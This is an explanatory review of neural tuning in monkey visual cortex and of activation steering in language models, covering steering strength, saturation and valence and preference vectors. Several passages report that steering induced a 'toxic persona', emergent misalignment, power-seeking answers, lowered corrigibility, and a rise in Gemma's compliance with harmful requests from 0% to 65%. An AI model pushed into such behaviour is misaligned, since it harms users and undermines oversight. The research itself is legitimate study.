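Researchers can measure the slope more directly in cells that respond to faces, because they can vary a face one property at a time. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) recorded from a small region of IT where nearly every cell prefers faces. They drew cartoon faces with 19 adjustable properties, such as the distance between the eyes, and gave each property 11 possible values.

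Among the responses that depended on a property, 62% were strongest at one end of its range. Cells preferred the most extreme values six times as often as the values just inside them, though the two looked much alike. Some of the extremes were far beyond what occurs in nature. The eyes ranged from almost merging into one to touching the edges of the face, and the most extreme face proportions were outside the range of any living primate. Two thirds of the tuning curves that peaked at one end were lowest at the other, and on average these were almost straight lines. Researchers call this ramp-shaped tuning.

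A caricature exaggerates the ways in which a face differs from the average, so it should drive such cells strongly. Ponce and colleagues cite an earlier study of this kind, *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Leopold, Bondar and Giese, 2006), for the finding that neurons often respond more to a distorted version of a picture than to the original. In norm-based encoding, a cell's firing reflects how far a face departs from an average face. Giese and Leopold (2005) had found that a model of this type fitted recordings from IT better than a rival model did. By contrast, few of the cells that Freiwald and colleagues recorded in their region responded least to the middle of the range, so the typical response ramped from one extreme, through the average, to the other.

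Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, turned the ramp into a general rule. They described each face as a point in a space of many dimensions and found that a cell's firing rate was proportional to how far the face extended along one axis of that space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as

r = c · f + c₀

where r is the response, f lists the features of the face, c gives the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Like the weighted sums in earlier sections, this one has no maximum.

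But the ramp may not continue in a straight line beyond the tested range. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* models the ramp as a sigmoid, which levels off. The ramp could also be one side of a bell curve. For example, a bell curve with height 1, a peak at x = 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has values of 0.32 at x = 0, 0.61 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2. These would be very hard to distinguish from a straight line in a recording. But at x = 8 the straight line would reach about 2.6, while the bell curve would fall to 0.04.

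One rule may also not cover the whole range. In Freiwald and colleagues' experiments, the strength of a cell's tuning depended on the presence of a whole, upright face. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found that the axes describing face cells' responses to faces were uncorrelated with the axes describing the same cells' responses to other objects. The cells switched to the face axes about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. A face that is exaggerated enough may stop triggering that switch, and the ramp measured on faces would then no longer apply. Brain imaging in people is consistent with this, since *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* found that extreme caricatures engage areas that respond to objects.

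### How the response falls away from the best image

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) measured neural responses to images near the end point of a search. They first evolved images for each site with BigGAN, the realistic-picture generator described in the previous section. Then they moved away from the final image along 10 to 20 directions in the generator's space and recorded the response at each step.

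Where the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a ramp. Where it had done poorly, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a ramp. A ramp therefore often means that the peak is further along. This could explain why some researchers find ramps in face cells while others find peaks, and it counts against the idea that the ramps rise indefinitely. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a successful search tends to stop where no direction raises firing further, and bell curves are expected at such a point. The informative result is that many searches reached such a point.

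A neuron's response falls more slowly in some directions away from its best image than in others, so quite different images can excite it nearly as much. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started from the image that most excited a neuron in a mouse's V1 and changed it in directions that preserve the response. Random changes produced images that were closer to the original, pixel by pixel, but these drew only 55% as much activity.

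The result of a search also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for each site, one with BigGAN and one with the generator from the 2019 study, which mostly makes textures without whole objects. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the response.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
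| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1, a search with BigGAN alone would not have improved on the starting images. In one IT experiment, the object generator produced a birdlike creature on grass and the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and the site responded about equally to both. The two images shared a curved edge, which in the first was the bird's neck, so the rest of the bird probably reflected the generator rather than what drove the site. Both generators were trained on photographs, which limited the searches.

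### The ceiling on firing rates

A neuron needs a brief recovery after each spike, so its firing rate has an upper limit. Freiwald and colleagues saw signs of a limit when they recorded cells' responses to the separate parts of a cartoon face. The response to the whole face was on average 42% of the sum of the responses to its seven parts, and a cell often fired at its maximum rate both for the whole face and for several incomplete ones. Other processes, such as inhibition between cells, could produce the same shortfall.

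The MIT result shows that V4 neurons can respond much more strongly than they did to the regular images in that study. A search that has stopped improving may have reached the neurons' limit, but it may also have found a local peak or run out of images that the generator can make.

When two images both drive a neuron at its maximum rate, its firing no longer distinguishes them, so a search that relies on that neuron alone gets no signal to go further or to return toward natural images. A group of neurons can still respond differently to the two images after one of its members has saturated. Ponce and colleagues evolved images to increase the average response of up to 32 sites at once, and in the three monkeys they tested this way, between 61% and 99.5% of the individual sites increased their firing.

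### From what excites a neuron to what an animal wants

In these experiments, an algorithm chose each new image and the monkey had no control over it, unlike the gulls, which could choose between two eggs. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, and in Wang and Ponce's study they received drinks for doing so. In the 2019 experiments, sessions lasted only as long as the monkey was willing to hold its gaze, even as the images drove the recorded site harder and harder. This gives no evidence that the monkeys wanted to see such images, although the activity of one site in so large a brain might be too little for them to care about.

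*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* connects images evolved in this way with gaze behavior. But a monkey may look at something because it is informative or threatening, so gaze is a poor measure of value. Offering the monkey a choice between an evolved image and a photograph, with the same reward for either, would be a better test.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to people. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) designed images for five regions of the visual cortex and showed them to two people in a brain scanner. Four of the regions responded more strongly to the images designed for them than to images designed for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. This comparison used only synthetic images,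 so it shows that the researchers could target a region, but not whether they pushed its response past its natural range.

*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closest to studying value. It examined the amygdala, a region involved in emotion that, in monkeys, also has neurons that track reward. The study fitted models that predict the amygdala's activity from a network's response to an image, then evolved images that raised the predicted activity. The models had done well on natural images, but the V4 models had too, and their accuracy fell sharply on synthetic images. A high prediction for a synthetic image is therefore weak evidence that a real amygdala would respond as strongly.

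## Turning up a concept inside a language model until the text breaks down

Researchers can strengthen a feature in a language model by changing the model's activations directly, without having to find an input that activates it. They can raise the feature as far as they like, but they can't choose how the rest of the network responds. Moderate increases put more of the concept into the text, while large ones usually make the text break down into repetition or nonsense.

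### How researchers steer a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. For every token in the text so far, the model has a running activation that passes through all of its layers. Each layer reads this activation and adds its own output to it, so a vector that a researcher adds at one layer stays in the sum until the end. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, v the steering vector and α the strength, steering replaces h with

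h + αv

Researchers usually choose a layer near the middle of the network, where features tend to represent abstract concepts, and add the vector at every token.

The simplest way to find v is to compare two sets of texts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used 500 texts that a language model had written to express a concept, such as evil or mathematics. For contrast, they used 500 texts that expressed the opposite or had no particular theme. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

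v = average with the concept − average without it

This method works for one concept at a time, and the researcher has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features. For an activation x, the value of feature i is

fᵢ = r(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where r is the ReLU function from the first section, eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder multiplies each fᵢ by a direction dᵢ that belongs to that feature, and adds up the results to approximate x. Training penalizes the error in this approximation and also the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the few that remain often correspond to something recognizable.

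Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To steer with a feature, the researchers clamped it, fixing fᵢ at a chosen value for every token. They did not change the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

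They also compared seven of these features with differences of averages computed from a few examples. The two methods worked about equally well for two of the concepts, but only the features worked for the other five. Differences of averages might do better with more examples.

Researchers measure strength in at least three ways: as a multiple of v, as a multiple of the highest value a feature reached in ordinary text, or as the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length. A strength of 5 can therefore be a much larger push in one study than in another.

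### Golden Gate Claude

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its highest values were almost all on references to the bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge and descriptions in several languages, and more weakly on other landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

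In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

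These replies exaggerate one concept but still answer the question. Paying the toll is a way to spend $10, and the story about the car is a love story. The replies don't show that the model valued bridges, because steering made everything related to the bridge more likely, including recommendations, and researchers chose the feature and its strength. Steering with emotion and preference vectors comes closer to testing value.

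Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature above its normal maximum to get any interesting effect, and they mostly worked with values between −10 and 10 times that maximum. They suspect that several related features are active together in ordinary text, so a single feature has to make up for the absence of the others. If so, setting one feature to ten times its maximum may take the activation as a whole less far outside the training range than it seems. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

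### How much steering a model tolerates

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering affects a model's other abilities. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. A test of medical questions gave similar results. If the strengths are in the same units as in the earlier work, the bridge feature at ten was outside this range, although it was not one of the 29. A steered model may therefore still write readable text after its accuracy has started to fall.

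Even between −5 and 5, features affected more than the topics they were labeled with. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's score on a measure of gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself increased it by about 4.

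The useful range can be much narrower in a smaller model. A replication of the bridge demonstration used the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The feature was in layer 15 of 32, where a typical activation has a length of about 15. The feature's highest value in ordinary text was 4.77. With an added vector of length 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

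The replication used a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. The best compromise was a steering strength of about half the typical activation length, which averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency over 400 prompts. Telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, without steering, scored higher on all three. At higher strengths, the model began to mention the tower less and wrote strings such as "E E E E".

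Ten times this feature's maximum would be about 48, or three times the typical activation length, and strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. Claude may have avoided gibberish at ten times its bridge feature's maximum because that maximum was a smaller fraction of the activation's length. If the maximum were 7% of the length, ten times that would be 70%.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar rise and fall across 50 behaviors in the same Llama model, at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Another language model scored how strongly each answer showed the intended behavior. On average, this score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, toward zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, continued to benefit from stronger steering.

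On a scale of 0 to 100, the steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 when the researchers told the model which role to play. The gap between steering and prompting depended on the kind of behavior. Steering matched prompting for personality traits, with scores of 91 and 88 for expressing the trait. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting 89. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model speaks but can't supply the knowledge that a convincing imitation requires.

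They also found that text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths when the vector came from more examples, at least for a vegan persona. Chance differences between the two sets of texts probably explain this. Averaging over only a few examples leaves some random variation in every dimension, and steering multiplies it along with the concept. With four times as many independent examples, the random part of the vector is about half as long. The image searches had a similar problem, because many small irrelevant weights could add up to most of an image.

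Coherence can collapse within a narrow range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports steering the first 16 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B while the model answered 313 prompts. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers passed a coherence test. At a strength of 3, only 63 (20%) passed, and at 5, only four did.

Features also differ in the strength they need. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. In one layer of Google's small Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold at strengths between 2 and 10, while the other 12 did not reach it even at 20. Features with many similar neighbors tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was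 −0.55 in the clearest case but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbors contribute to the effect because, if two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity c (1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular), adding α of one also adds about αc of the other.

### Why more strength does not give more of the concept

Most layers in current language models begin by rescaling their input to a standard length, using layer normalization or a similar step. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and the steering vector added to it is perpendicular and has length a. By Pythagoras, their sum has length √(1 + a²). Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the original activation to length 1/√(1 + a²) and the steering vector to a/√(1 + a²).

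| Length of steering vector (a) | Original after rescaling | Steering vector after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The feature that the next layer receives therefore has a maximum, even though the experimenter can increase a without limit. Raising a from 2 to 10 increases the steering vector's part by only about 12%, but it shrinks the original's part by 78%, which removes most of what the model had computed from the prompt.

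Each later layer rescales its input, so its output stays within a fixed bound, but the steering vector can grow without limit. A strong enough vector therefore dominates the running sum at the end of the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength increases, the model's output approaches a fixed set of probabilities that depends only on the steering vector, not on the prompt or the text already written. The model then draws every new token from the same probabilities, and if one token has most of the probability, the model repeats it.

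Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered several models at a strength of 200 and recorded the ten most likely next tokens. Steering toward mathematics produced words such as "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean", and steering toward medicine produced "cardiovascular" and "clinical". The results for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Even at this extreme strength, the likely tokens were still related to the concept, although producing words about lying does not amount to telling a lie. The association was weaker when the researchers steered early layers.

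They also explain why most words become more likely at first and then less likely. Their simplified model has no rescaling and assumes that the network has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering changes the probability p(z) of each token z to

p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / S

where M(z) is the average log probability of z in texts with the concept minus its average in texts without it, and S is the sum that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

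Suppose a model can output only three words and we steer it toward mathematics. Let M be 0 for "the", 1 for "number" and 2 for "algebra".

| Strength (α) | "the" | "number" | "algebra" | Both mathematical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average. At α = 2.25, the average passes the M of "number". The word's probability is about 32% at that point and falls as steering increases further. Only the word with the highest M keeps gaining. The response for the concept as a whole levels off, the response for most single words peaks and then falls, and the text becomes far less varied.

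Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most related words rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The share of texts in which another model detected the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve that leveled off. In some cases it dropped at certain strengths because a punctuation mark had become the most likely token and the text degenerated. The models' errors in predicting ordinary text increased with steering in either direction, roughly in proportion to α² when α was small. At high strength the errors leveled off, as expected once the output no longer depends on the input.

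Rescaling explains the far end of the curve well, but some models break down much earlier. In the Eiffel Tower replication, adding a vector of length 11 produced gibberish at a layer where the typical length is 15, which makes a only about 0.73. If the two vectors were perpendicular, the original activation kept 81% of the rescaled length, and most of the information from the prompt should have remained.

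Part of the damage probably comes from a feedback loop in which steering makes the model more likely to write "Eiffel", and each "Eiffel" in the text makes another one more likely. The replication improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower by sampling less randomly and mildly penalizing tokens the model had already written. The later layers may also process the altered activation badly because they learned from activations in which this feature was never so strong.

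### Steering as a move off the manifold

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two effects of steering separately, which they called preference and utility. For each question they had two written answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. They defined preference as the log of the ratio of the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. They based utility on the sum of those probabilities, so it falls when the model stops giving sensible answers of either kind.

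In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose linearly at low steering strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually leveled off too. Scaling up small changes to a model's weights produced curves of the same shape.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, which takes up only a small part of activation space. The later layers learned to process activations near this surface. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the surface. The researchers call the later layers' ability to process the activation its validity, and they assume that validity decays with distance from the surface. For positive strengths m, they write it as

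D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)² / L]^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which the line meets the surface. L is larger if the line stays close to the surface for longer, and p controls how steeply validity falls. They then model the two effects as

preference = (k·m + β) · D(m) + b

utility = c · D(m) + d

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and β, b, c and d are constants. Preference gains from the push and loses from the decay, while utility only loses. These formulas fit the measured curves closely, accounting for more than 95% of the variation in most cases.

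The formula fits the tested range well, but this is weaker evidence that distance from a manifold is the cause than it appears, because the formula can produce responses of very different shapes. When m is large, m · D(m) changes in proportion to m^(1 − 2p), so the response keeps rising if p is below ½, levels off if p is ½, and peaks and then falls if p is above ½.

Rescaling alone can produce a curve of this kind. With m₊ = 0, L = 1 and p = ½, D(m) equals 1/√(1 + m²), which is the original activation's part in the earlier table. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare steering vectors of equal length that produce activations differing in how ordinary they are. If only rescaling mattered, the vectors should do about the same damage.

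In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered along a curve that follows the data. They first estimated how curved the activation space is. For random pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path that stays near the data by the straight-line distance. On a flat surface the ratio would be 1. Many pairs had much higher ratios, and the curvature differed between concepts.

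The method uses coordinates built from products of an activation's entries, in which a curved surface becomes flatter. It converts the activation to these coordinates, moves it in a straight line toward the concept's average, and converts the result back, so the straight line becomes a curve in the original space. It then restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates could not capture.

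On artificial data shaped like a sphere, straight steering pushed points far off strongly curved surfaces, while curved steering kept them closer. Raval and colleagues then tested two small language models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matched each behavior. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

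| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

The results for longer written answers were mixed. In Llama, straight steering raised the rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, and curved steering raised it by 26. In Phi, straight steering raised it by 61 points and curved steering by 100. Straight steering also had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers, so a poorly chosen straight direction may account for some of the curved method's advantage there.

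These experiments suggest that the direction an activation moves matters as well as the distance. They do not show that a curved path can continue indefinitely, because the method learns the curve from existing activations and must extrapolate beyond them. Some concepts may also have no extreme. Raval and colleagues cite work in which a language model's activations for the days of the week form a circle, so moving further along the curve from Sunday leads back to Monday.

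### How the choice of strength hides part of the curve

Researchers usually want to change a model's behavior while keeping its text coherent, so they limit how strongly they steer it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, steered OpenAI's GPT-4o with a feature for a "toxic persona" and measured how often its answers became malicious. They used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and their curves stop there. A curve still rising at that point could level off or fall at slightly higher strengths.

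Filtering individual answers has a similar effect. Khan and colleagues removed outputs that were shorter than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable for the unsteered model. This removed about 24% of the data in layer 20. They also left one deeper layer out of their main analysis because its outputs had collapsed. In the Qwen experiment, an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. At a strength of 5, only four of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

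These choices make sense for controlling a model, but they leave out the steering strengths that matter most for studying extremes. The published curves mostly cover the range in which a concept becomes exaggerated, and fewer studies record what happens beyond it. Those that do, including the Eiffel Tower replication and the work of Bas and Novak, mostly found that the concept weakened again or that the text stopped making sense.

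Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, show how much steering can achieve without a large push at every token. They steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty, using only settings that kept at least 90% of its normal coherence. Adding the same vector at every token lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability, and they collapsed at higher strengths.

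One alternative first measures how far each token's activation already extends in the honest direction. It leaves activations past a threshold unchanged and moves the rest to a target, set at the average for honest answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations. This raised the model's score on a test of honesty from 54% to 81%. It still reduced general ability in this case, because it also changed the many neutral texts that fell below the threshold. But the method no longer adds to a feature that is already high, and the experimenter can set the target within the range that honest answers normally reach.

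## Turning up good and bad inside a language model

In 2026, several research groups looked for directions in language models that represent how good or bad something is, or which tasks a model prefers, and steered the models along them. Such a direction, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is a value representation if it also influences the model's choices.

### Where the directions come from

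In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) collected short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read them. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average for all the other emotions' stories. They then found the axis along which the 171 vectors differ most. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of this research, notes that this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are. Joy and contentment were toward one end, and fear and sadness toward the other.

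The model's activations also shift gradually along the axis in response to ordinary text. In a prompt about taking Tylenol for back pain, for example, they shifted as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous.

Stories about joy and fear are full of words that people associate with good and bad. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to avoid such associations by training language models in a maze whose tiles held three emojis with no obvious emotional meaning. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. At each step, the model read its coordinates and the emoji in each direction, then answered N, E, S or W. One emoji gave a reward of 20, another a penalty of 10, and the third a penalty of 0.1 per step. The researchers called them Gold, Mold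 and Path, but the model never saw those names.

After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that ended on Gold and subtracted the average for all other moves. They did the same for Mold. The two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if reward and punishment were two ends of one scale.

Some of this opposition may come from the subtraction. If the maze had only Gold and Mold, the two vectors would be exact opposites, whatever the model had learned. With three endings, equally common and equally different from one another, the cosine similarity would be −0.5. An outside replication, davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, helps separate the effect of subtraction from that of learning. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 once the model had mastered the maze, so most of the opposition came from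 learning. In a smaller Qwen model, it was −0.54, hardly stronger than the −0.5 that subtraction could produce. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it was +0.09.

The vectors also affected behavior unrelated to the maze. Adding the Mold vector made a model's answers more negative in tone and lowered its confidence in them. The model also refused more requests and repeatedly interrupted sound reasoning to claim it had made a mistake. Adding the Gold vector had the opposite effects. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, activations were further toward Gold after right answers than after wrong ones.

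The controls suggest that this axis existed before maze training. The vectors had the same effects in models never trained on the maze, and the results held when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emojis. The results also largely held when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of correct moves. Han and colleagues conclude that training connected the maze to the model's existing estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals, which they call functional welfare.

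It is less clear whether this scale is the same as the emotion axis. After maze training, the Gold and Mold vectors fell on the pleasant and unpleasant sides of an emotion axis built the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues', while those from untrained models did not. But the cosine similarity was only 0.12, so the two directions shared little more than 1% of their squared length. The maze also had only three reward values, so it can't show whether the model would represent a reward of 200 as better than one of 20.

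### From representing value to choosing

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model carried out. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to calculate a score for each task, so that models usually chose the higher-scoring task in a pair. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations at the end of a task's description. The probe's weights form a direction, which they call the preference vector.

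On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the probe's training.

A probe could do this by recognizing kinds of task, without representing their value to the model. To check, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. Normally the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones on the same topics. When Gemma played the evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A second probe, trained on another network's representation of the same text, still scored the harmless tasks higher. In Qwen, the gap between harmless and harmful tasks narrowed but did not reverse.

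To steer Gemma's choices between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for the first task's words and subtracted it from those for the second. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The preference vector also steered Gemma's choices when it played any of six characters, and could make the evil character choose a harmless task.

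Two results limit what this shows. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and Williams points out that removing the direction from Gemma's activations left its ordinary choices essentially unchanged. So although the vector is enough to control a choice, Gemma can evidently make choices without it.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering a model into a good or bad state affects a choice it makes after the steering has stopped. They built their steering vector from 448 short passages, half describing positive states such as contentment and relief, and half describing negative states such as dread and frustration. They took the difference between the model's average activations on the two halves, then removed the ten directions in which neutral passages varied most.

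In each session, the model visited two "zones" with meaningless names such as Zone K7. It visited each one six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steered the model during its visits to one zone only. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The measure was the choice margin

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

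where p is the probability that the model gives to each name.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also made the descriptions of that zone more cheerful. The model might have been responding only to its own words. To separate the two, Berg and Kaiser used the cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model keeps for every token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. Processing the same words without steering produces a different cache. The difference

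Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

therefore measures an effect that the visible text can't explain.

In a stricter version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and the researchers applied the vector only while building the cache. In one such session, full positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. This raised the probability of choosing the steered zone over the other from 86% to 97%. The model would have chosen that zone either way, so the measure can pick up influences too weak to change a decision.

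In OLMo-2-32B, the main model in the study, Δm rose steadily from the most negative dose to the most positive. Four of the other six models also showed a clear effect. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five of these models. The reversal is evidence that steering didn't just make one zone's name a more likely answer to any question. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects in the same five models.

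The developers of OLMo also released versions from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appeared. It was small in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. It reached nearly full strength after direct preference optimization, a stage that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.995 between any two stages. The model therefore had a scale from bad to good before that scale had much influence on its choices. By the definition used here, the scale became a value representation only when later training gave it that influence.

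### Why pushing down works better than pushing up

Gilg and colleagues shifted Gemma's choices across the full range by steering two tasks in opposite directions. When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, strong enough downward steering made Gemma reject it every time, but upward steering made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that the response is saturated because Gemma already assigns a high value to most everyday tasks.

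The limit can't come from the probability of choosing a task, because the chance of choosing the steered task, averaged over both tasks in every pair, starts at 50% and can rise as far as it can fall. Either the value itself or the way the model reads it must respond less to an upward push than to a downward one.

The saturating function from the first section, v = min(x, 1), behaves in this way. Suppose that two tasks both have x = 0.9, that steering changes x by 0.5, and that the chance of choosing task A is

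1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (v_A − v_B)))

| Steering | Chance of A if v = min(x, 1) | Chance of A if v = x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A up | 73% | 99.3% |
| A down | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| A up and B down | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

When both tasks are steered, the two functions give almost the same result, because under the saturating function most of the effect comes from pushing B down. A swing from 1% to 99% could therefore occur even if steering can barely raise a task's value.

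If saturation is the reason, an upward push should have a larger effect on tasks that Gemma values less. Some evidence fits this prediction. Steering every token upward by 5% of the typical activation length raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

But Gemma also responds unevenly to steering that has nothing to do with value. As a check on their neutral vectors, Berg and Kaiser asked Gemma whether the pace of its surroundings was fast or slow. Without steering, it leaned toward "slow", with a log-odds of −2.3 for "fast". Steering toward "fast" raised this by 4.6, while equally strong steering toward "slow" lowered it by 23.5. A ceiling on value can't explain that difference. Berg and Kaiser used larger doses than Gilg and colleagues and applied them at a later layer, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, part of the asymmetry between good and bad may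 come from how Gemma responds to steering in general. Pushing up harmless tasks that Gemma ranks low would be a better test of saturation, which predicts a large effect there.

Berg and Kaiser found a different asymmetry. When they let OLMo control its own steering, it often removed a negative vector but rarely added a positive one.

### What happens at the largest doses

Berg and Kaiser set each model's maximum dose at the strongest level that still produced usable text. At least 75% of the steered passages had to pass an automatic check that flagged very short answers, repetition and a narrow vocabulary. The text also had to shift measurably in the intended direction, although they relaxed this condition if no dose met it. The table gives each model's maximum dose as a share of its typical activation length.

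| Model | Maximum dose | Effect of the hidden state on choice |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | clear |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | clear |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | clear |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | only when asked which zone to avoid |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70% | clear |
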